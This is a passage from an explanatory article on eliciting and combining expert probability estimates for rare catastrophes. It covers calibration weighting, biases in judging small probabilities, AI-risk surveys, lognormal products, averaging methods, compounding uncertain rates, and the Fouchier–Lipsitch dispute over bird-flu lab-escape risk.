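Calibration largely determines the result because it varies by a factor of more than 400 between these experts, while informativeness varies by a factor of about three. If the weights depended on informativeness alone, Carla would get half the weight.

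Ana gets four times Ben's weight because of two questions out of ten. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences. In their example, two experts give the same ranges, but four of one expert's medians happen to be exactly right. That expert scores lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because the scoring counts an exact hit as below the median. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane want at least 15.

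### How accurate the experts are

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered calibration questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies failed.

The test is lenient. With ten questions, an expert can pass even when four of their 90% ranges miss the truth, as Ben did. An expert generally fails only by missing about half the time or making errors that mostly go in the same direction. A specialist's 90% range is therefore probably too narrow for an analyst to use unadjusted.

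To test whether weighting helps on new questions, Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the panels on the rest. The weighted panel had a higher combined score (calibration times informativeness) than the equally weighted panel in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical ratio of weighted to equally weighted scores was about 1.6. The weighted panel gave narrower ranges but was slightly less well calibrated, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. This is a mixed result for catastrophe estimates, because a range that leaves out the worst plausible values can do more harm than one that is too wide.

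Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck alone explained the differences between experts, by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If it did, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke has a stake in the success of his own method, and some specialists reject the method, but this is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their uncertainty.

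### Very small probabilities

Most calibration questions are about ordinary quantities, and very small probabilities are harder to judge. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of major risks, describes these judgements as unstable. People usually ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them.

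The response format matters too. The institute found that members of the public gave different answers when it asked for odds instead of percentages. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought experts and practised forecasters were probably less affected, and described low-probability forecasting as "very little studied". The effect may arise because 1% already looks small on a percentage form, while "1 in a million" is as easy to write as "1 in a hundred".

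According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers who compare odds of "1 in 500" and "1 in 700" may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. Asking experts for every probability as a count out of the same total, such as 100,000, avoids this.

The number of answer options can also change the probabilities people give. Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues report in *Reasoning about extreme events* that people often start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust, which tends to leave their estimates for rare outcomes too high. They would start from 50% with two options and from 20% with five. The psychologist Barbara Mellers wrote in an email published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that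 precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

Experts may also stay too close to a number they have just seen. Hemming and colleagues therefore hold back background data until after the first round, whereas Murray and colleagues provide base rates, incident reports and similar past cases when they ask for estimates. An expert without a base rate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but an expert who has one may hardly move away from it. An analyst could ask for estimates before and after showing the data to see how much they change.

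Recent events have a similar effect. Vasiljevic and colleagues cite a survey in two Californian counties, where 34% of residents considered earthquake insurance unnecessary before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and only 5% did afterwards, although one earthquake provides little evidence about the long-run risk.

Splitting an outcome into likelier steps avoids many of these problems, but not if one of the steps is itself extremely unlikely.

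### Steps that nobody has observed

Experts with good calibration scores may still be poor judges of steps that nobody has observed. Ideally, calibration questions cover the same subject as the real ones, and their answers become known soon after the elicitation. If that is impossible, analysts use questions from neighbouring subjects. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a new combination of parasite and oyster, in which the calibration questions were about other combinations. For the toxin step, an analyst might ask about laboratory accidents or industrial production, but an expert could answer those questions well and still know little about terrorist groups.

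Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on one another. This is a concern for chained estimates, because each step probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Analysts usually apply the classical model to continuous quantities. A version for event probabilities exists, but it needs many more calibration questions and is rarely used.

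In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting) were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on long-range forecasting has found that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If both groups do equally well on questions that can be checked, their records give no reason to prefer one group's answers to questions that can't.

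When a step has no record of its own, experts often borrow a base rate from a reference class. Usually several classes are available. Here are three for the toxin step, with invented counts:

| Reference class | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All groups known to have tried to make such a toxin | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Groups known to have obtained the ingredients | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Professional laboratories trying a published method for the first time | 30 of 50 | 60% |

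The 5% includes groups that never obtained the ingredients, so it is too low for a step that assumes they have them. The 25% matches the condition but comes from only two successes in eight cases. That is compatible with true rates from about 5% to 60% (a 90% confidence interval), which is too wide a range to rule out either of the other answers. The laboratories provide more cases, but their staff are trained and do not have to hide. Failed plots that nobody discovered are missing from the counts, which would make the rates for terrorist groups too high.

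The choice of class can change the final estimate twelvefold, and the data do not show which class is right. Experts should at least name the class they used and explain how they adjusted its rate, so that the analyst can show the result for each class. Most past cases also come from attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues therefore use base rates for the risk without AI and ask experts separately how much a system of a given ability would change that risk.

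### Asking about the outcome directly

An analyst could skip the steps and ask experts how likely the final outcome is. Two large surveys published in 2026 did this for harm from AI.

Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. They divided AI risks into 24 domains, and experts rated only the domains they knew. For each domain, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilisation. Assuming no additional measures against AI risks, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The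 average was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% in five domains.

The response format may have raised these figures. An expert who had no idea of the answer and divided 100 points equally among five levels would give 20 to catastrophic harm, close to the highest averages in the study. Equal division would also give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and the most severe domains scored about 3.5, so the panel did not divide the points equally. But experts who started from equal shares and adjusted too little could have ended up near 10%.

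Averages can also hide disagreement. If four out of five experts say 2% and the fifth says 45%, the mean is 10.6% and the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about catastrophic harm and describe their figures as a summary of expert belief rather than as calibrated frequencies. Even so, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, points out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks.

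The other survey is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports median answers from a panel in May and June 2026. The events in the two surveys differ considerably:

| Survey | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, in one risk domain | Five years to 2030 | At least 10% in 18 of 24 domains |
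| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | Experts 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

The two groups' answers are not very consistent. The institute's experts gave a one in four chance that a major AI-driven event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an event with as few as 50 deaths, from any AI-related cause. The MIT panel gave a higher chance, 21%, to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths and its period was slightly shorter.

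Part of this gap may arise because the surveys used different panels, because means are being compared with medians, and because the MIT study included intangible harms. The MIT experts may also have added up losses over the five years. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were almost $21 billion in 2025, so five years of such losses could pass $100 billion without any single disaster. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat either survey as a precise measurement.

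Chained models usually estimate something much narrower than the institute's 62%, such as the yearly frequency of one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, or how much AI increases it. The 62% also covers accidents, and forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, it is roughly a 4% chance per year. Both that figure and a chained estimate of one in 10,000 a year for a particular biological attack could be correct. Adding up the MIT figures would not give an overall risk, because the domains overlap and, as Saeri and colleagues note, catastrophes in different domains are probably correlated.

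To check a chained estimate, an analyst would have to ask the panel directly for the probability of the same event, with the same attackers, harm and period, before showing them the product of their step probabilities. If the direct answer is a hundred times higher, either the experts have overestimated a tiny probability or their steps leave something out. The panel can then review the steps to look for the one they no longer believe.

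## What happens when wide ranges are multiplied

An analyst has to combine the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. In the imaginary four-step attack, each step has a best guess of 0.1 and a 90% range from 0.033 to 0.3. The best guesses multiply to 0.0001 successes a year, or one every 10,000 years. Given the ranges, the true frequency could easily be nine times higher or lower, and its average is more than twice the product of the best guesses.

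### Adding logarithms

Sums of uncertain quantities are easier to handle than products, and logarithms turn one into the other:

ln(P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄) = ln P₁ + ln P₂ + ln P₃ + ln P₄

If the errors in the four judgements are independent, the variance of this sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the four variances. Independence means that learning that the first step is easier than expected gives no reason to think the second is too. In practice the errors are often not independent, and the range of the product can then be much wider.

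Each range in the example runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. A lognormal distribution fits such a range well, because the logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is

σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668

The variance of the logarithm is 0.446 for one step and 1.784 for the sum of four, so the standard deviation of the sum is 1.336, twice that of a single step. Doubling a distance on the logarithmic scale squares the factor it represents, so an uncertainty of a factor of three either way becomes a factor of nine. The product has a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% range from about 1.1 in 100,000 to 9 in 10,000.

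A product of independent lognormal quantities is exactly lognormal. With other distributions, the product is often roughly lognormal. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of lecture slides, explains this by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and applying the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Four steps are not many, though, and one step with a very wide or oddly shaped distribution can make the approximation inaccurate.

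Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, pointed out that an analyst can do such calculations on a desk calculator. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, offers a similar shortcut for the ratio between two percentiles. If the steps are uncertain by factors of k₁, k₂ and so on in either direction, the product is uncertain by a factor K, where

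ln K = √((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …)

Because the formula squares each term, the widest range dominates. If three steps are uncertain by a factor of 2 and the fourth by a factor of 30, the product is uncertain by a factor of 37. Knowing the first three steps exactly would only reduce this to 30, but narrowing the fourth from 30 to 10 would reduce it to 13. An analyst with time for one more round of questions should ask about the fourth step.

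### Multiplying the lows and the highs

Multiplying the four lower limits together, and the four upper limits together, gives a range that is too wide for a 90% range. In the example it runs from 1.2 in a million to 81 in 10,000, a factor of 6,561, whereas the correct 90% range spans a factor of 81. The wider range contains 99.9% of the probability, because all four steps would rarely be at the same extreme together. The chance that all four exceed their upper limits is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or one in 160,000.

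Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the same problem in risk assessments that use a cautious upper estimate for every input. If each of the four steps is at its 95th percentile, the product is at about its 99.95th. With ten such steps, the true value would exceed the product only about once in ten million cases. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed ways to measure the gap between a cautious estimate's actual percentile and the percentile used for its inputs. Such an estimate can still be useful as a deliberate worst case, as long as nobody reads it as a 95% upper limit.

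### Mean and median

The median of the product is the product of the medians if the steps are lognormal. But expected frequency is a mean, and the mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

For each step the mean is 0.125 instead of 0.1. The mean of the product is 0.125<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4 in 10,000.

If the steps are independent, multiplying their mean probabilities gives the correct mean for the product, whatever the shape of their distributions. For example, if two independent steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.09, which is the square of 0.3, the mean of each step. For any two steps, the mean of the product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is zero when the steps are independent.

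A common error is to multiply medians and call the result an expectation. If a success would kill 10,000 people, this error puts the expected harm at one death a year instead of 2.4. Multiplying the most likely values is worse, because each lognormal curve peaks at about 0.064, and four of those multiply to 1.7 in 100,000, about 15 times too low. The next table shows how quickly the gap between mean and median grows for four equally uncertain lognormal steps, provided their probabilities stay well below 1.

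| Uncertainty of each step, either way | 90% range of the product, either way | Lows and highs multiplied, either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 9 | 81 | 2.4 |
| Factor of 5 | 25 | 625 | 6.8 |
| Factor of 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 50 |

Both the median and the mean are valid summaries. In the running example, there is a 75% chance that the true frequency is below the mean of 2.4 in 10,000, so anyone betting on which side it lies should choose the lower one. But the highest tenth of the possible frequencies contributes about half of the mean, and an insurer who ignored them would charge too little. Some analysts lead with the median, as in one model of AI-enabled biological attacks, but readers who want to know the expected harm also need the mean.

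The analyst also has to know what an expert meant by a best guess. An expert asked for the chance that the next group to reach a step will succeed should already have averaged over all the success rates that seem possible, so the answer is a mean and the analyst can multiply it directly. An expert who instead gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess for the number of successes among 1,000 groups has probably given a median or a most likely value. If the four answers of 0.1 were means with the same relative spread, the expected frequency would be 1 in 10,000 and the median would be 0.4 in 10,000.

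### Monte Carlo simulation

When the formulas do not fit, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each step's distribution and multiplies the values together. One round might draw 0.08, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.13, which gives 1.1 in 10,000. After perhaps 100,000 rounds, the analyst finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of the products and averages all the products to estimate the mean. For the running example, this only reproduces the formulas' results, but the same program can add up several routes or handle steps with unusual distributions.

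The simulated mean can be unstable because it depends on a few very high products. With 10,000 rounds, its typical error is about 2% in the running example, but about a third if each step has a median of 0.01 and is uncertain by a factor of ten. Running more rounds reduces this error.

They don't help if the assumed distribution is wrong. Ferson and Akçakaya, in *When input distributions are unknown*, note that analysts often lack the data to choose a distribution and have to assume one, sometimes a default such as a triangle. Many distributions share the same median and 90% range. In the running example, the lognormal curve puts a 5% chance on each step's probability being above 0.3, and the average value in that region is 0.41. An expert might instead believe that if a step's probability is above 0.3, there must be a known trick to it, and the chance of success is then about 0.9. This leaves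 the median and the 90% range unchanged, but the mean of each step rises from 0.125 to 0.15, and the expected frequency doubles to 5 in 10,000. Analysts who need a mean should therefore ask the experts what the world would look like if the true value were above their upper limit, and how high it could then be.

Lognormal curves also have no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. This hardly matters for a step with a median of 0.1. For a step with a median of 0.5 and the same threefold uncertainty, the upper end of the range would be 1.5, and 15% of the draws would exceed 1. Replacing those draws with 1 lowers the mean of the step from 0.62 to 0.55. Over four such steps, the mean of the product falls from 0.15 to 0.09. Another solution is to apply the uncertainty to the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which keeps every probability below 1. Odds of 1,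 uncertain by a factor of three, correspond to probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

The lognormal distributions in a US Defense Department model of explosives accidents allowed probabilities above 1, and large uncertainties could push the expected number of deaths unreasonably high. The model also raised the estimated risk without good reason by treating some point estimates as medians when their developers had not meant them that way.

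### How many civilisations are there?

The best-known demonstration of what wide ranges do uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, which makes it puzzling that nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the puzzle comes from using a single value for each factor.

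Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented case in which the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the factors' middle values gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 civilisations, and the chance of none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But when they drew the factors at random, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The mean is 100 in both calculations, but drawing the factors at random lowers the median to about nine and makes very low values more likely.

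"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by drawing each factor in the Drake equation at random from published values. The mean was 53 million and the median was 100, but the expected number was below one in 30% of the draws. The paper then repeats the calculation with its own subjective estimates of the uncertainty in each factor. This gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of a number below one. The same inputs therefore imply both a huge expected number of civilisations and about an even chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

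The second result depends heavily on one judgement. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they still found a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. The range for this factor is so wide, and its effect so lopsided, that the product of all seven factors is not close to lognormal. A biologist who thinks the origin of life is much better understood than that has no reason to accept the 52%. The 30% doesn't depend on this judgement, but calculating it involves treating disagreement among published guesses as a measure of scientific uncertainty.

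### From 18.7% to 1.6%

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow applied the same method to the risk of an AI takeover. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each premise in a version of Carlsmith's chain. Pooling the answers for each premise and multiplying the results gave 18.7%. Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a respondent at random for each premise and using that person's answer. The geometric mean of the forecasts, calculated on the odds, was 1.6%, which Froolow presented as the best estimate of the risk. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%.

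A geometric mean multiplies n values and takes the nth root, so very low values pull it down a long way. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. Several critics replied that the arithmetic mean is the right number for a bet, and a simple check supports them. Froolow's results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the probability of a takeover, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

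A game with two coins shows the same thing. A player wins if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but the player has no idea which. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. Over many such games, with a new second coin each time, the player would win 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so a player who relied on it would turn down good bets.

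A group that rebuilt Carlsmith's model in software found that widening the uncertainty around his original probabilities lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The apparent reassurance therefore comes from the median. The group also pointed out that the effect reverses if the chain describes survival, as Soares prefers. Wider uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival, which makes the world seem more dangerous.

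Uncertainty changed the answer about aliens because a galaxy contains billions of stars, and each is another chance for a civilisation to arise. If the chance per star is known to be one in a billion, a civilisation will almost certainly arise somewhere, but if the chance might be far lower, the galaxy may be empty. The takeover model contains only one trial, so its probability is the average over everything the analyst considers possible.

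Froolow accepted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean but said the main point was the shape of the distribution. A homeowner told that the yearly risk of fire is 10% may buy insurance. If the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, the homeowner should first find out who did it. This is a good argument for research into the most uncertain premises. However, the spread in Froolow's results comes from disagreement among survey respondents, and reading it as a 50% chance of living in a safe world requires a further argument. The simulation also mixed answers from different people as if the answers were independent. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3%.

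### Averaging experts who disagree

The same choice arises earlier, when several experts give different probabilities for one step. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one of whom says 10% and the other 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The popular alternative, which the title rejects, is the geometric mean of the odds:

√(1/9 × 1/99) = 1/29.8, or a probability of 3.2%

Defenders of the geometric mean object that the arithmetic mean nearly ignores a confident low answer, even though the expert who gave it may know something important. If the second expert says one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.0%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.33%. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the answers before or after the experts account for new evidence, as long as the experts agree on how strong that evidence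 is.

The geometric mean has the better record on questions with known answers. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, for which lower is better. The geometric mean scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. The advantage is small, and such tests provide little evidence about very rare events, for which a method's estimates can be off by a factor of a hundred without much effect on its Brier score.

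For catastrophes, the geometric mean can seriously understate the risk when one estimate is extremely low. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a billion. The geometric mean is about one in 95,000, which seems low enough to keep the bridge open. But if there is an even chance that the first engineer is right, the risk is at least 5%. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others say.

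The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If they rely on incompatible assumptions and one of them must be right, the analyst should average their probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If each has weighed all the evidence and their answers differ because of errors in judgement, the geometric mean is often more accurate. No formula that uses only the probabilities can work every time. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Ann and Bob each look at their own card and give Cat a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so Cat must have it and is certain to win, yet every kind of average gives 50%.

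One of Froolow's critics suggested a sensible compromise for chained estimates. The analyst pools the experts' answers for each input with the geometric mean, puts a distribution around the pooled value to represent the remaining uncertainty, and reports the arithmetic mean of the final result. This lets a well-informed low answer influence the estimate without losing the high values that account for most of the expected harm. But the distribution has to be wide enough to include the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

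### Risks that last for many years

The mean is the right probability for a single trial, but compounding it over many years gives too high an answer, as with the attack that might be impossible. The same happens when every possible rate is above zero. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1%, with probability 0.9, or 10%, with probability 0.1. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

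If this were a known rate, the chance of at least one event in 50 years would be 1 − 0.9891<sup>50</sup>, or 42%. Calculating the chance for each rate separately gives a much lower figure:

| Yearly chance | Probability that it is the true one | Chance of an event in 50 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.9% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 14.3% |

The correct answer is 14%, a third of the figure for a known rate. The expected number of events is 0.545 in both calculations, if the event can happen more than once. With the uncertain rate, 0.5 of that comes from a one-in-ten chance of about five events. Events after the first raise the average but not the probability that at least one occurs. The simulated galaxies were empty for the same reason, except that the events there were counted across stars instead of years.

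Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) uses Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of a 1.17% chance of nuclear war per year, which she based on historical evidence, experts and forecasters. Compounded over a 75-year life, this gives a chance of nearly 60%. When commenters objected that the years are not independent, Marginal Revolution replied that this would not make the total smaller and could make it larger. The total could be larger if, for example, the danger grows every decade. But if the annual rate is constant and the years are linked because nobody knows what that rate is, the total is always smaller.

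How much smaller depends on the spread of plausible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same averaging to rewards that may never arrive. In one convenient case, low rates are the most plausible and higher ones become steadily less so, following an exponential curve with mean k. The chance of no event in t years is then

1 / (1 + kt)

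With k at 1.17% and t at 75 years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 53% if the rate is uncertain, so the chance of a war in a lifetime is 47%. With a known rate, the chance of a war would be 58%. The gap grows with time because the chance of avoiding war falls exponentially with a known rate and much more slowly with an uncertain one. Over 300 years, the chance of avoiding war is 22% with the uncertain rate and 3% with the known one.

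*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same correction with a model in which each peaceful year lowers the estimated risk. If the risk starts at 5% a year, the chance of war over a century is 99.4% with a fixed rate and 83% with this model. With more realistic inputs, the chances are 76% and 57%.

An analyst who wants a figure for several decades therefore needs either the whole distribution of yearly rates or expert estimates made directly for the full period. A published mean isn't enough to reconstruct the distribution.

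## When the steps are not independent

The expected frequency of 2.4 in 10,000 a year for the imaginary four-step attack is based on the assumption that the errors in the four judgements are unrelated. Analysts often also assume that the steps themselves are unrelated. Either assumption can be false when the other is true. Several steps can depend on the same cause, such as the attackers' skill, and a panel can make the same error in several judgements if, for example, it wrongly believes that skilled attackers are rare.

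### Events that share a cause

Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a competent group with a 55% chance of completing each of the four steps, and the rest come from groups with a 5% chance at each. Averaged over all attempts, every step has a 10% chance, and multiplying these averages gives 1 in 10,000. But the competent groups alone succeed in 0.1 × 0.55<sup>4</sup>, or about 92 in 10,000, of all attempts. The product of the averages is therefore about 90 times too low, even though each average is correct.

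The chain rule still works if the analyst uses conditional probabilities. Most groups that pass the first step are competent, so the chance of passing the second step is 0.33, the third 0.52 and the fourth 0.55. Multiplying these by the initial 0.1 gives the correct probability of passing all four steps.

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about once in 1,000 times. But if losing either pump were enough to cause an accident, the shared cause would slightly lower the chance of an accident, from 1.99% to 1.89%, because more of the failures would coincide. In a terrorist plot, a theft that alerts the police makes the later steps harder, and attackers who react to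 defences make the steps depend on each other in further ways.

### Judgements that share an error

Experts can answer the right conditional question at every step and still repeat the same mistake. The same panel often judges all the steps after reading a single briefing. If the panel underestimates how much help attackers can find online, all four of its answers will probably be too low.

In the running example, the logarithm of each step probability has a variance σ² of 0.446. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the summed logarithms is

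4σ² × (1 + 3ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance of each error comes from a source common to all the steps. The median of the product stays at 1 in 10,000 whatever the correlation, but the range and the mean grow quickly:

| Correlation between errors | 90% range of the product, either way | Expected frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 9 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| 0.25 | Factor of 18 | 4.8 in 10,000 |
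| 0.5 | Factor of 32 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 1 | Factor of 81 | 30 in 10,000 |

Capping step probabilities at 1 gives the last figure, 3 in 1,000. Without the cap, it would be 3.5 in 1,000. With a correlation of 1, multiplying the lows together and the highs together gives the correct 90% range, because a panel that is wrong about one step is equally wrong about all of them.

The mean rises because all four steps are more often easier than expected at the same time, and these cases contribute most of the expected frequency. Shared errors matter less when the analyst adds up several routes, because they widen the range of the sum but leave its mean unchanged.

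### A dispute over bird flu

Both kinds of dependence came up in a dispute in the microbiology journal *mBio* in 2014 and 2015. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters of such experiments hoped they would help identify dangerous natural strains, while critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for this kind of work.

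*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with an estimate that multiplied two probabilities. US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level, over 2,044 laboratory-years. The infection rate at that level was therefore at least 0.2% per laboratory-year, because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at other levels. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. The product is a risk of a global outbreak of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

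They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their lower figure for deaths in the pandemic itself, 2 million, seems to be an error for about 20 million. Their lower inputs multiply to 17 million, and the expected 2,000 deaths follow only from the larger number.

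Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, including better containment and staff vaccination. Rozell reports in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that Fouchier responded to their figures at a symposium that December by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

A month later he published numbers of his own. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and adjusted them for the precautions in his laboratory:

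| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per person-year | Below 1.4 in 100,000 | Counted: no viral infections in 70,000 person-years at US laboratories |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | Measured, for flu vaccines in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drug after an exposure | 0.2 | Measured, in other settings |
| Onward transmission from an infected worker | 0.05 to 0.6 | Modelled by others, for pandemic flu |
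| Less virus shed after vaccination and treatment | 0.01 | Assumed, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | Assumed: one contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Weaker spread between humans | 0.5 | Assumed, after experiments in ferrets |

The first four factors give the chance that a worker becomes infected:

1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup> per person-year

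The other four give the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on:

(0.05 to 0.6) × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

The product is at most 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per person-year. For the ten people with access to the laboratory, this means less than one such event in 33 billion years. Fouchier called the risk negligible and pointed out that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

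His result is about 40 million times lower than the one he was answering. Most of the difference, a factor of 200,000, comes from four numbers that he assumed and nobody had measured. The measured effects of the vaccine and the drug account for a factor of 14. Another factor of 14 comes from his reading of the accident reports, in which he left out bacterial infections and counted people instead of laboratories.

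### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, agreed that extra precautions should lower the estimate somewhat but disputed nearly every factor. They called the factors of 0.1 for better containment and 0.01 for quarantine arbitrary. They also objected to the starting rate. A record of no infections in 70,000 person-years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to 3 in 70,000, so Fouchier's limit of 1 in 70,000 is too low. The 70,000 person-years also included work on bacteria, although he had excluded bacterial infections from the count. In addition, many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it. Government laboratories that recorded hours of actual work had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 full-time years.

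Fouchier may also have counted some of the protection twice. Many of the laboratories in the accident reports vaccinated their staff and treated suspected exposures, so their infection rate already reflects part of the benefit of these measures.

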